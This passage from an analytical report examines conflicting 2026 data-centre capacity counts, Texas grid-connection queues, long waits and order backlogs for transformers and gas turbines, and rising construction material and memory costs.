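| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | 5 GW | Sites over 50 MW, announced since 2024 and due in 2026, worldwide |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | 7.5 GW | Space for rent in eight established North American markets |
| Jefferies, in The Register, June 2026 | 12 GW | American sites due in 2026 |
| BloombergNEF | 15.9 GW | The United States |
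| JLL, in Steele, mid-2026 | 66 GW | North America, including 28 GW that owners are building for themselves |

Most of the gap between the two property firms' figures probably comes from geography and ownership. JLL places 77% of the capacity under development in newer markets such as West Texas and Ohio, which CBRE's eight markets leave out. The firms may also draw different boundaries for markets with the same name. JLL reports that Dallas–Fort Worth gained more than 2 GW in the first half of 2026, while CBRE puts the total for all data centres in its Dallas–Fort Worth market, old and new, at 1.4 GW.

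These differences matter because a small change in one count can look like a turning point for the whole industry. CBRE's total fell from 6.4 GW at the end of 2024 to 6 GW at the end of 2025. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) reported this alongside a fall in new projects, from 49 GW in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 GW in the fourth, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Together, the two falls made it look as if the market was losing confidence.

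Both signs soon weakened. CBRE's count rose 24.8% in the next six months to a record, and the firm attributed the earlier dip to projects waiting for power. CBRE (2026) found that tenants had signed for 80% of the space under construction, up from 74% a year earlier. If tenants had been withdrawing in late 2025, that share should have fallen.

Wood Mackenzie's figures are harder to reconcile. Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1* (2026) reports 36 GW of new projects for the first quarter of 2026, down 19% from the previous quarter. That implies about 44 GW for the fourth quarter of 2025, but the earlier figure was 25 GW. Presumably the firm later found more projects from that quarter, in which case much of the slump came from counting too early.

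The amount under construction is hard to interpret because it also rises when projects take longer. If builders start 3 GW every year and each site takes two years, 6 GW is under construction at any time. If shortages extend construction to three years, the total rises to 9 GW, even though builders start no more than before and nothing opens for a year. A fall can mean that builders have started less or finished more. CBRE's record total has at least two causes, since the firm reports that more projects are starting, which is good news, but also that power constraints are lengthening construction.

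### Forecasts for 2027 and first-time builders

The same pattern is repeating for 2027. IIR Energy, another firm that tracks projects, expects about 37 GW to open in the United States that year, but land clearing had not begun for about 20 GW of it by 4 August 2026. SynMax finds that the median project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a typical site not yet cleared in August would open in February 2028 at the earliest. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* (2026) says that SynMax therefore expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts in 2027. That would be far below the plans but still several times what opened in 2025.

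Industrial Info Resources, IIR's parent company, interprets its own data optimistically. In *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*, published in October, it accepts that the reports of delays and cancellations are real but says they are "not the whole story".

Much of the doubtful capacity belongs to companies that have never built a data centre. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) found that first-time builders are developing 52 of the 100 largest American projects, with a combined capacity of 87 GW. Experienced developers are also planning projects much larger than any they have completed. BloombergNEF compared the size of each of the 100 projects with that of the largest one its developer had already delivered. The median project was 2.1 times as large in early 2015 and 8.7 times as large at the end of 2025.

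According to BloombergNEF, hyperscalers take 5.3 years to develop a site, while other, less experienced companies take 8.4. Of that 3.1-year gap, 2.7 years arise before construction starts, while developers are securing land, permits and power. Construction itself takes the two groups nearly the same time, roughly 2.3 and 2.7 years. Whether construction has started is therefore a better guide to a site's opening date than a press release.

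Aurora Energy Research, an energy consultancy, tried to filter out the weakest projects from 780 GW of American announcements. It kept 277 GW that had control of a site, a permit or an active request for a grid connection. According to Latitude Media's *The data center boom has a newcomer problem* (2026), newcomers were responsible for 145 GW of that. Another 51 GW came from companies whose plans were 10 to 500 times their operating capacity. The remaining 81 GW, about a tenth of the original total, came from developers with a solid record. Since a grid request alone was enough to pass Aurora's filter, the 277 GW probably still includes a good deal of speculation.

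In October the research firm Bernstein judged about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible, according to a Financial Times report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is close to Aurora's 277 out of 780, or 36%. Bernstein's percentage refers to gigawatts, however, so a few very large, implausible projects could account for much of the rest. EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) makes this point and contrasts the figure with Goldman Sachs's estimate that about half of the capacity planned for the next few years might be ready on schedule. The two estimates measure different things, since a credible project can still be late.

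Developers could still build a lot even if only a small share of their projects is credible. Wood Mackenzie had counted 331 GW of disclosed American capacity by early 2026, and 35% of that would be 116 GW. In July, BloombergNEF raised its forecast for 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW since December. It estimates how much of the pipeline will be finished by applying past completion rates. Mark Daly, who co-wrote the forecast, conceded in Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* that these rates could be "too generous". They come from years with fewer inexperienced developers and less competition for equipment, so a surge of weak announcements can raise such a forecast when it should lower the assumed completion rate.

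Parekh also cites a count by RegLayer, which sells regulatory data. It found at least 47 large American projects that had been late, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and considers the number conservative. The count is hard to interpret without a total. It would be under 5% of the thousand or so projects that Currence follows, though the two lists surely differ. It also combines delayed projects with ones that won't be built, so subtracting Sightline's nine cancellations from it would not measure a trend.

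### What the Texas queue contains

Requests for grid power produce the largest numbers. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of them data centres. That is nearly five times the highest demand Texas has ever recorded, about 85 GW. JLL puts the total capacity of data centres that exist or are under construction in the state at 26 GW.

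Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the queue as "phantom" data centres. Data centres make up 87% of the 410 GW queue, or about 357 GW, so this leaves about 46 GW of data-centre requests that they take seriously. Some of the phantom requests come from landowners hoping to attract a buyer. Others are duplicates, filed for several candidate sites by a developer who wants one campus. Wang says that developers also often announce projects in parallel to see which gets permits and power first. A company that needs 1 GW and applies in four places adds 4 GW to the queue. When one application succeeds and the company drops the others, the queue shrinks by 3 GW even though the company still needs 1 GW.

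A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants for a grid connection to document their control of the site, pay at least $100,000 for the utility's study and accept terms that let the grid operator cut their power. The fee alone can't deter much when a gigawatt of data centre costs about $44 billion. Proving control of a site is a bigger obstacle for developers who have announced a project but haven't secured land. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow once the rules took effect.

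So the queue can shrink because the rules changed or grow because power is scarce, even if demand for AI stays the same. Nationwide, requests from large users rose from over 500 GW in December 2025 to over 1,000 GW six months later, by SemiAnalysis's count. Customers' need for computing is unlikely to have doubled that quickly. Signed contracts with utilities are a more conservative measure. Business Report counts 183 GW of American projects with construction or supply agreements, and roughly 600 GW still looking for power.

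### Completions, and what counts can show about demand

Full-year completion figures for 2026, which would settle part of the argument, will not exist until 2027. Developers finished more capacity in the first half than Sightline's construction count implied. Steele reports over 2 GW finished in Dallas–Fort Worth and 1.7 GW in Austin and San Antonio. Together, these two Texan markets opened about three quarters as much in six months as Sightline had found under construction worldwide for the whole year. JLL includes sites that Sightline would ignore, which explains part of the difference, but the result still favours SemiAnalysis's position on missing construction. CBRE, which covers a narrower group of markets, expects few completions there in 2026.

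Both firms may be able to claim success even after the final totals are known, because SemiAnalysis forecast how much capacity would exist at the end of the year, while Sightline forecast what share of the sites on its own list would be late. Capacity could match SemiAnalysis's forecast even if half of Sightline's 140 sites are still unbuilt. Analysts also disagree about years that have already ended. Sightline puts the capacity that opened in 2025 at nearly 6 GW, while Jefferies, cited in BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*, puts it at 8.9 GW.

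The announced pipeline is the least useful count for measuring demand. When an early proposal fails, usually no equipment orders are cancelled, because the developer never placed any. Wood Mackenzie estimated that only a third of a 241 GW pipeline was under construction, and Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* uses that estimate to argue that the boom is largely imaginary. The estimate does show that announcements are unreliable. But a third of the pipeline is about 80 GW, and companies that start building that much are spending money because they expect tenants.

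Construction starts and signed leases are better evidence than announcements because both commit someone to paying. JLL finds that tenants or owners have committed to 95% of the space under construction, which it takes as a sign of scarcity. But hyperscalers make up 59% of tenant demand in its figures, neoclouds 11% and AI companies 7%, and these companies also rent from one another. The high commitment rate could equally mean that several leases depend on the same expected customer.

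The most telling number would be how many projects their owners stop after securing land, permits and power. A shortage cannot easily explain those decisions, but a lack of finance can. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that projects at this stage are mostly continuing on schedule. If they are right, the companies paying for data centres still wanted to build them in mid-2026, however much their customers eventually spend.

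## Waiting times and order books for power equipment and grid connections

A developer with land, permits and money may still wait years for a transformer. Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to a Bloomberg article that Tom's Hardware summarised. But one missing part can keep the whole site from opening, because current has to pass through each part in turn.

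### What the equipment does

A transmission line brings power to a large site at a very high voltage, often 138,000 volts or more, because high voltages waste less energy over long distances. A large power transformer in the site's substation lowers this to tens of thousands of volts, and smaller distribution transformers beside the buildings lower it to a few hundred. Switchgear includes circuit breakers, which cut off the current within a fraction of a second if something fails, and it lets engineers isolate one part of the site for repairs while the rest keeps running.

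Sites that make their own power use gas turbines to drive the generators and may also need step-up transformers, which raise the voltage for transmission. A missing main transformer can leave a finished campus without power, whereas a missing distribution transformer might delay only one building.

Higher prices do little to discourage buyers because the equipment is a small part of the budget. Epoch AI estimates that the land, building, power and cooling for 1 GW cost about $14 billion. A developer that borrowed all of it at 8% would owe about $93 million a month in interest. A large step-up transformer cost almost $3 million in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection*. Six of them, enough for roughly a gigawatt, would cost about $18 million. The developer could pay five times that price to open one month earlier and still save money.

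### How long buyers wait and what they pay

The transformer waits in the table come from *Mind the gap* by Wood Mackenzie, which surveys the industry on delivery times. The price rise for large power transformers comes from POWER Magazine, which used the same surveys. The circuit-breaker range comes from Virtue Market Research's *Transmission & Substation Equipment Lead Times*, and the turbine price from the law firm Foley & Lardner, which cites Wood Mackenzie. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports the delivery date that GE Vernova, a large American manufacturer, now offers for turbines.

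| Equipment | Wait | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average in mid-2025 | Up 77% since 2019 |
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks on average in mid-2025 | $1.9 million in 2019, almost $3 million in 2024 |
| Distribution transformers | Shorter, and improving in 2025 | Up 80% since 2019 for one small type |
| Switchgear | Falling slightly in mid-2025 | Rising |
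| Circuit breakers for 345,000 volts and above | 1 to 5.5 years in 2024 | Rising |
| Large gas turbines | New reservations are for 2031 | Up 195% since 2019 |

The transformer figures are more than a year old, but waits do not seem to have changed much since. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* finds that most power transformers still take over 12 months to arrive, and the largest over 24. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that waits had stabilised somewhat over the past year, though most critical equipment still took more than a year.

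How much waits have lengthened is less certain. Sightline, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says that large transformers typically took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can take up to five years now. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives 7 to 14 months before the pandemic and well over 24 months now, with some specialised units approaching 36 to 48. Wood Mackenzie's average of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, is within Sightline's pre-2020 range but at least double Fayyaz's pre-pandemic figure. Sightline also exaggerates the change by comparing a typical wait in the past with the longest waits today. Fayyaz cites an International Energy Agency survey which found that average waits had almost doubled since 2021, and this is probably a better guide than the five-year figure.

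Some of the extra cost of transformers is profit for the manufacturers. Transformer prices used to follow steel and copper prices, but Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had risen fourfold. Prices could therefore fall a long way if the shortage ended, even if metal prices stayed the same. Data-centre cost overruns caused by transformer prices are partly the result of this shortage, which will last only as long as orders exceed output.

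### Why factories are slow to expand

POWER Magazine reports that since 2019, American demand has grown 274% for generator step-up transformers and 116% for substation power transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that in 2025, supply would fall short of demand by 30% for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers.

In Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), manufacturers blame the slow expansion on shortages of raw materials and technical labour. Manufacturers build large transformers mostly to order, and workers wind many of the coils by hand, so a factory cannot double its output just by hiring untrained workers. Adding production capacity also takes two or three years. Hitachi Energy, for example, announced a transformer plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028.

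A shortage of a single component can delay a transformer even when the factory has enough copper, winders and everything else it needs. One such component is the bushing, an insulated sleeve that carries a live conductor through the transformer's metal wall. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that suppliers quote three to five years for the bushings used with tap changers, the devices that adjust a transformer's voltage.

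This helps to explain why GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for Trench, a bushing maker that already supplies it. GE Vernova (2026) forecasts that Trench will have revenue of $1.9 billion in 2028 and keep about 36% of it as profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The purchase does not itself increase the supply of bushings, but Trench has opened a factory in North Carolina that should start making equipment for 765,000-volt lines in late 2027. Trench has doubled its annual revenue since April 2024. Unless most of that increase came from higher prices, it suggests component makers can expand output when buyers pay enough.

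Turbine makers have a similar problem with the hot section, the part that must withstand burning gas. Wood Mackenzie analyst Aurora Tenorio, cited by Foley & Lardner, blames late hot-section components and a lack of specialised workers. Siemens Energy is running its plants around the clock, and GE Vernova had already added hundreds of manufacturing workers by October 2025, according to Utility Dive. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market while the three largest makers expand.

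The big manufacturers do not lack money. GE Vernova doubled its share-buyback limit to $20 billion in October. Siemens Energy announced buybacks of up to €9 billion more in November, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). They may be returning cash because shortages of labour and components stop them from expanding faster, or because they doubt the orders will last. Turbine makers have reason for caution because they expanded for a boom around 2000 that soon collapsed.

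The transformer shortage could ease fairly soon if new factories open as planned. Rystad expects factories with a capacity of nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes a year to open in 2026, with the largest share in the United States. One gigavolt-ampere of transformer capacity can carry roughly one gigawatt, but the new factories will equip far less than 200 GW of data centres a year because power passes through several transformers on its way to a chip and utilities need many of the new units themselves.

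### Waits for grid connections

Utilities buy the same transformers and breakers as data-centre developers, so the equipment shortage also lengthens the wait for grid power. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that this wait has reached seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. A utility may also need new power plants before it can promise a large supply. In December 2025, regulators in the state of Georgia let Georgia Power add almost 10 GW of generation by 2030, though the company had forecast three years earlier that it would need only 0.4 GW. They attribute about 80% of the new demand to data centres. Utilities that meet such demand with gas must also wait for turbines.

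Developers often have to pay for the connection. Under a Georgia rule adopted in January 2025, large users pay for the transmission and distribution lines that serve them. Regulators have since begun investigating whether Georgia Power applies the rule properly, so other customers may have been paying part of the cost of those lines.

Analysts sometimes confuse the wait to connect a data centre with the wait to connect a power plant. Foley & Lardner cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that the median project in the connection queue takes more than five years to start operating, and that most projects drop out. The law firm uses these failure rates to doubt that data centres in Texas will be connected by 2030. But the laboratory's figures cover power plants applying to supply the grid. A solar farm can fail for reasons that don't apply to a data centre, such as a low price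 for its power. These failures affect data centres indirectly, because each unbuilt plant leaves a utility with less power to offer.

### Ways round the queue

For developers who choose on-site generation, turbines are cheap compared with the chips they power. Foley & Lardner reports that prices are heading for $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. That is $600 million for a gigawatt, or a little over 1% of Epoch AI's $44 billion figure for a complete data centre. The turbine price excludes the rest of the power plant and the fuel. The longer wait is usually for the turbine, and a single large project can fill a factory's schedule. A proposed 9.2 GW power project in southern Ohio could need 24 to 30 heavy-duty turbines. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of turbines in the second quarter of 2026, according to Jaffe (2026), so at that rate the project would take GE Vernova's entire output for about nine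 months.

On-site gas plants also need permits and pipelines. At its New Mexico campus, Oracle avoided waiting for the grid but had to wait for turbines, then an air permit, and then a pipeline. One application listed 34 turbines of two makes, and the choice would depend on what was for sale. State officials found that the plants could emit more nitrogen oxides than the limits Oracle had requested. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and emit much less. The fuel cells still need gas, and the planned pipeline had neither a complete route nor federal approval.

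Knuhtsen and colleagues report that hyperscalers now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site. Ordering this early ties up money and may leave a company with equipment that does not suit the final design. It also lengthens the queue, so other buyers have to order earlier too. Makers want part of the price in advance, and the usual 10 to 15% on $600 million of turbines is $60 million to $90 million. A hyperscaler can easily afford that, but a new developer may have to borrow it, so a shortage of equipment can also leave smaller companies short of finance.

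Some companies buy power equipment from China, which supplies nearly 30% of American imports in some categories of transformer and switchgear, and over 40% of imported batteries. Tom's Hardware reports that American imports of large Chinese transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, although Canada, Mexico and South Korea supply more. Knuhtsen and colleagues think that Elon Musk's AI company xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan, and say few buyers will publicly admit to such purchases. Buyers may have to pay tariffs, and they become more exposed to trade disputes.

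Hyperscalers have other options that would be too expensive for most developers. Meta is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a power plant for Meta's use, and Oracle has agreed to supply the utility DTE with batteries to support its own demand. Other companies buy land that already has a grid connection or will soon get one. The largest companies' willingness to pay for earlier power is evidence that they expect to use it, though it doesn't show whether their customers will cover the cost.

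### How firm the orders are

Turbine makers have orders for many years of production. GE Vernova's order book grew from 46 GW at the start of 2025 to 83 GW by the end of that year and 122 GW by September 2026. The company expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026. Jaffe gives 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines in the summer of 2026. Foley & Lardner puts global orders at 110 GW and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW. If both figures are annual, the backlog would grow by about 45 GW a year, or roughly eight months of production.

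These figures show that buyers are ordering more than factories can produce, but they are slow to reflect changes in demand. If a factory has four years of orders and new orders suddenly fall to half its output, it still has three and a half years of orders a year later, so the waiting time is almost as long as before. New orders therefore signal a change in demand much earlier than the length of the queue does.

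New turbine orders have slowed, as GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on 28 October (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*). In the second quarter, the company signed 20 GW of orders and reservations and shipped 3 GW. Its total of outstanding orders and reservations then rose by only 6 GW in the third quarter. Unless shipments changed a great deal, it signed about 9 GW that quarter, less than half as much as in the second. Customers may have become less enthusiastic, or they may see little point in paying now for a turbine that will arrive in 2031. One quarter is also too short to establish a trend, since a few very large orders can change the total.

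The 122 GW includes slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule before the customer places a firm order. GE Vernova's separate backlog of $197 billion is firmer because it covers revenue under signed contracts, including many years of maintenance. New orders in the third quarter were worth $29 billion, almost twice as much as a year earlier after adjusting for acquisitions and similar changes, and power equipment led the growth. The likely reason orders grew despite the slowdown in turbines is that customers turned earlier reservations into firm orders, which would raise the value of orders without adding to the gigawatt total. It would also mean that those customers were serious about buying when they made the reservations.

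Deposits make an order more credible, but a deposit of 10 to 15% does not rule out duplicates. The deposit on turbines for a gigawatt could be $60 million, while a month's interest on a finished but unpowered site could be $93 million. So a developer might reasonably pay for a second reservation, and later abandon one of the two, if it expected to save even a month. Deposits also protect manufacturers less when prices fall. A customer that has paid 10% on a turbine has a reason to cancel if the same turbine later costs 20% less elsewhere. Turbine prices have almost tripled since 2019, so they may have room to fall.

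The terms of a deposit matter as much as its size. Virtue Market Research describes contracts in which the owner authorises non-refundable deposits on transformers and switchgear before the full project is approved. An order backed by such a deposit, with a cancellation fee that rises as work proceeds, would be much firmer than a refundable reservation. Manufacturers generally keep these terms confidential. GE Vernova's gigawatt total also does not separate cancellations from new contracts. The total would have been the same whether customers signed 14 GW in the third quarter and cancelled 5 GW, or signed 9 GW and cancelled nothing.

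Cash flow is harder to misread than order books. GE Vernova's operations generated $6.1 billion in cash in the third quarter, against net income of $1.3 billion, and Windkraft-Journal reports that Siemens Energy's free cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion in its 2026 financial year. A manufacturer's cash flow usually exceeds its profit by so much when customers pay before delivery, though other changes in working capital can have the same effect. If deposits explain most of the difference, many buyers have put substantial sums at risk.

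Much of this money has no direct connection with AI. Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue reaffirms outlook as orders jump*, a news summary, attributes about a third of GE Vernova's paid turbine reservations in late 2025 to hyperscalers. Their direct share of its grid equipment orders was far smaller. Utility Dive reports that hyperscale data centres had ordered $900 million of electrical equipment by October 2025, up from $600 million in all of 2024. Phillips (2026), in *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*, puts that business's equipment backlog at $42.2 billion a year later, up 60%, which implies about $26 billion at the time. The data-centre orders equalled only about 3% of that. The true share must be higher because utilities also buy equipment to serve data centres, as in Georgia, but old grids and new factories would keep transformer makers busy even without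 AI.

### What happens if many buyers withdraw

Most cancelled projects never ordered any equipment, so they cost manufacturers little. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that if a buyer does cancel an order, the manufacturer gives its place in the queue to the next buyer. This is a good description of what happens when one developer drops out, because GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked three to four years ahead on their main products.

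An order book is a less reliable guide to future work when many buyers cancel for the same reason. Suppose manufacturers together make 10 transformers a year and have orders for 40, which looks like four years of work. But only 20 builders are waiting, and each has ordered two, hoping to get one sooner. In the first year, 10 builders receive a transformer and cancel their other order, which removes 20 orders from the queue. The other 10 do the same in the second year, and no orders are left. If a manufacturer had responded to the four-year queue by starting a factory that took two years to build, it would open just as the orders ran out, even though the number of data centres had not fallen.

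A milder version has already happened with pole-top transformers, the small units that serve houses. Wood Mackenzie found that many American utilities stockpiled them in 2022 and 2023. New orders then fell and waiting times shortened, although households were using electricity as before. The earlier orders were real purchases, but they were larger than the utilities' continuing yearly need.

How easily a supplier can replace cancelled orders depends on who else wants the product. A utility replacing an old substation might take a large transformer that an AI company no longer needs, if the voltage and design suit it. Turbine makers also have customers outside the AI industry, and GE Vernova's recent orders include some from Brazil and Qatar. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment mainly for data centres, has fewer other customers. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that high AI demand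 has lifted profit margins at Vertiv and its competitor Schneider above 20%. If data-centre companies stopped buying at the same time, these suppliers could lose both the orders and the prices that produced those margins.

Even a large withdrawal of buyers might look like good news at first, because those remaining would get their equipment sooner. If waits shorten because new factories have opened, manufacturers should be shipping more each quarter while new orders hold up. If waits shorten while shipments stay flat and new orders keep falling, buyers are leaving the queue, though some may only be cancelling duplicate orders.

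## Cost indices and builder surveys: materials, components and labour

A data centre can go over budget because materials, computer parts or labour become more expensive, and the effect of each increase depends on that item's share of the total cost. Power equipment gets much of the attention because a site cannot open without it, but chips and servers make up far more of the budget.

### What a gigawatt costs

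Recent cost estimates for a 1 GW site, including its computers, range from about $35 billion to $47 billion. The highest comes from Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn expects a site with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. The racks would cost about $32 billion, or 69% of the total. Epoch AI's older estimate, $30 billion of hardware in a $44 billion site, gives almost the same share.

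McKinsey's April 2025 figures imply a cost of $41.6 billion per gigawatt, according to *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, a compilation of published estimates. McKinsey assigns 60% of this to chips and computing hardware, 25% to power, cooling and electrical systems, and 15% to land and building. The research firm Bernstein is at the low end, with figures that imply roughly $35 billion. It attributes 39% of spending to AI processors, Techflie (2025) reports. This is lower than other estimates of the computing share because it excludes the rest of the server and the network.

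Estimates for the building and its plant also vary. *Data centre construction cost trends*, from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, puts the cost of an ordinary air-cooled data centre at $9.5 per watt in Charlotte, North Carolina, $13.3 in Silicon Valley and $15.2 in Tokyo, the most expensive market. Liquid-cooled data centres in the United States cost 7 to 10% more, so the building and plant for an AI data centre there should cost between $10 and $15 per watt, or $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, citing industry benchmarks from 2026, puts the figure at $20 billion or more. Some of that gap may come from equipment that other analysts count as part of the computers.

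### Which price rises matter most

If electrical equipment makes up 10% of a project's cost and its price rises by half, the total rises by 5%. The table repeats this calculation for each part of a 1 GW site. It uses Epoch AI's $44 billion total and divides the $14 billion not spent on computers according to Turner & Townsend's averages for liquid-cooled American data centres. The split is approximate, partly because Epoch AI's $14 billion includes land.

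| Part | Cost per GW | Share of total | Increase in total if its price rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and network | $30 billion | 68% | 34% |
| Electrical systems | $6.7 billion | 15% | 8% |
| Cooling and other mechanical systems | $4.6 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | $1.4 billion | 3% | 2% |
| Shell and interior finishes | $1.3 billion | 3% | 1% |

The electrical share here is higher than the "less than 10%" that GlobeSt and others repeat from Bloomberg. Bernstein's breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* supports the higher figure, with generators and turbines taking about 6% of spending, transformers 5%, and uninterruptible power supplies (batteries that carry the load until the generators start) 4%. Bloomberg may have counted fewer kinds of equipment.

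Which input drives an overrun depends on whose budget it is. A developer that supplies only the building spends nearly half its money on electrical systems, so a 50% rise in their price adds 24% to its costs. That could wipe out its profit if it has already fixed the rent. The same rise would have little effect on the total costs of a tenant who buys the computers, but a 20% increase in server prices would hurt that tenant badly.

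Servers also wear out or become outdated sooner than buildings. Epoch AI converts each dollar of capital into the yearly payment that would recover it, with a return, over the asset's life. The payment is 24 cents for servers and 13 cents for buildings, so a $1 billion overrun adds $240 million a year if it is on servers and $130 million if it is on the building. In this model, a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the computers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven, a larger effect than any plausible change in the price of steel would have.

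### Steel, copper, aluminium and concrete

Construction materials have become much more expensive during 2026. Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), an American trade association, used official producer price indices to calculate that input prices were up 2.8% on the year in December 2025 (FEA, *US Construction Input Prices Rise 2.8% Year-Over-Year in December*). By October 2026 the annual increase was 11.5% (Obando, 2026, *‘Scorching-hot’ construction input prices are more difficult to pass along*).

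In Glass Magazine's *Construction Materials Prices Jump 2.2% in September, Up 11.2% Year Over Year* (2026), ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, attributed "a substantial portion" of the rise to fuel prices and the conflict in Iran. Data centres are probably not the main cause, because house builders face almost the same increase. The National Association of Home Builders' *Building Material Prices 10% Higher than a Year Ago* (2026) puts it at 9.8% in the year to October. But the comparison can't rule out some effect from data centres, since both groups buy copper in the same market.

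The next table shows how much the increases differ between materials. The aluminium figure comes from YCharts' *US Producer Price Index* (2026), and the figures for steel and for copper and brass come from Construction Citizen's *AGC's Data DIGest* (2026). The copper wire figure is from FEA and the precast concrete figure from Construction Owners. The ready-mix figure is from NAHB's *Building Material Price Growth Remains Elevated in November* (2026), and the diesel figure from Glass Magazine's *Construction Input Costs Climb 7.1 Percent in Past Year* (2026).

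| Input | Change over one year | Year ending |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium mill shapes | Up 37% | April 2026 |
| Steel mill products | Up 21% | January 2026 |
| Copper and brass mill shapes | Up 16% | January 2026 |
| Copper wire and cable | Up more than 22% | December 2025 |
| Precast concrete | Up 5.5% | September 2025 |
| Ready-mix concrete | Down | November 2025 |
| Diesel fuel | Up 44% | July 2026 |

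Metal prices were still rising in August 2026, when copper, switchgear and several metal products cost at least 10% more than a year before (Obando, 2026, *Cost spikes hit bevy of construction materials*). Aluminium prices may have levelled off, since the index for secondary (recycled) aluminium was almost the same in October as in June (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Producer Price Index by Commodity*).

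Annual rates can exaggerate a change in prices. The annual rise in steel prices jumped from 4.6% in November 2025 to 20.7% in January 2026. Much of that jump came from a lower base, because the steel index had fallen 6% between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Montana Department of Transportation's *2025 Steel Prices* (2025). Steel is also cheaper than it was after the pandemic, with the index down from a peak of almost 450 in December 2021 to 312 in December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports.

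Tariffs are an important reason metal prices have risen faster than concrete prices. The United States charges 50% on imported steel and aluminium. If a tonne of steel costs $800 from either a foreign or an American mill, the tariff raises the import's price to $1,200. The American mill can then charge almost as much without losing customers, although its own costs have not changed. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), a second trade association, believes that domestic producers are doing this, according to the National Demolition Association's *How Double-Digit Increases in Aluminum, Steel and Copper Costs Impact Construction* (2026). The rise in metal prices in the producer price index is consistent with that view, because the index tracks what domestic producers receive and excludes the tariff itself.

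Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm, found a 13.3% rise in construction commodity prices, according to Contractor's *Construction Commodity Prices Jump 13.3% as Materials Take Over Cost Pressure* (2026). The firm blames limited metal supplies and high demand as well as tariffs. The price of ready-mix concrete offers a rough check on how much demand contributes, since builders buy concrete locally and tariffs hardly affect it. That price fell in the year to November 2025 despite the data-centre boom, though weak house building would have pulled it down. To the extent that tariffs cause an overrun, the overrun is not evidence of a physical shortage or a bubble, and the government could remove the tariffs at any time.

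Materials alone cannot explain a large overrun on a complete AI data centre. If everything except the computers became 11.5% more expensive, a $44 billion site would cost $1.6 billion more, or less than 4%. Estimates of rack prices differ by more than this increase. Morgan Stanley puts a Vera Rubin rack at around $8 million and Foxconn at $9.1 million, a difference of $3.9 billion over 3,557 racks.

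Contractors' bids are more useful than material prices for judging demand, because a builder can pass on higher costs only if the customer is willing to pay. Few customers across American construction were willing, and bid prices rose by only 2.7% in the year to November 2025 (AGC, 2026). In Turner & Townsend's survey of data-centre specialists, however, 47% reported that bids had risen by 6 to 15% over the past year, and another 21% reported more than 15%. The survey had more than 280 respondents worldwide, according to Nasni Consultants' *Rush to Build AI Data Centers Pushes Global Infrastructure to Limits*.

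These answers may overstate the typical rise, since Turner & Townsend's index for air-cooled data centres rose only 5.5% in 2025, after 9% the year before. AI sites are probably under more pressure. Building's *Power availability cited as major barrier in survey of data centre sector* reports that 83% of respondents to the same survey thought the supply chain was poorly equipped to deliver advanced cooling. Developers evidently still wanted data centres enough to pay for increases well above the usual rate.

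### Memory and other computer parts

Memory prices have risen much faster than those of building materials. Micron's average price rose by more than 60% in one quarter, and Tunguz reports that contract prices for server solid-state drives rose by 80%, also in a single quarter. He traces the shortage to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit next to an AI processor. A gigabyte of it takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so manufacturers that switch to it make much less memory overall.

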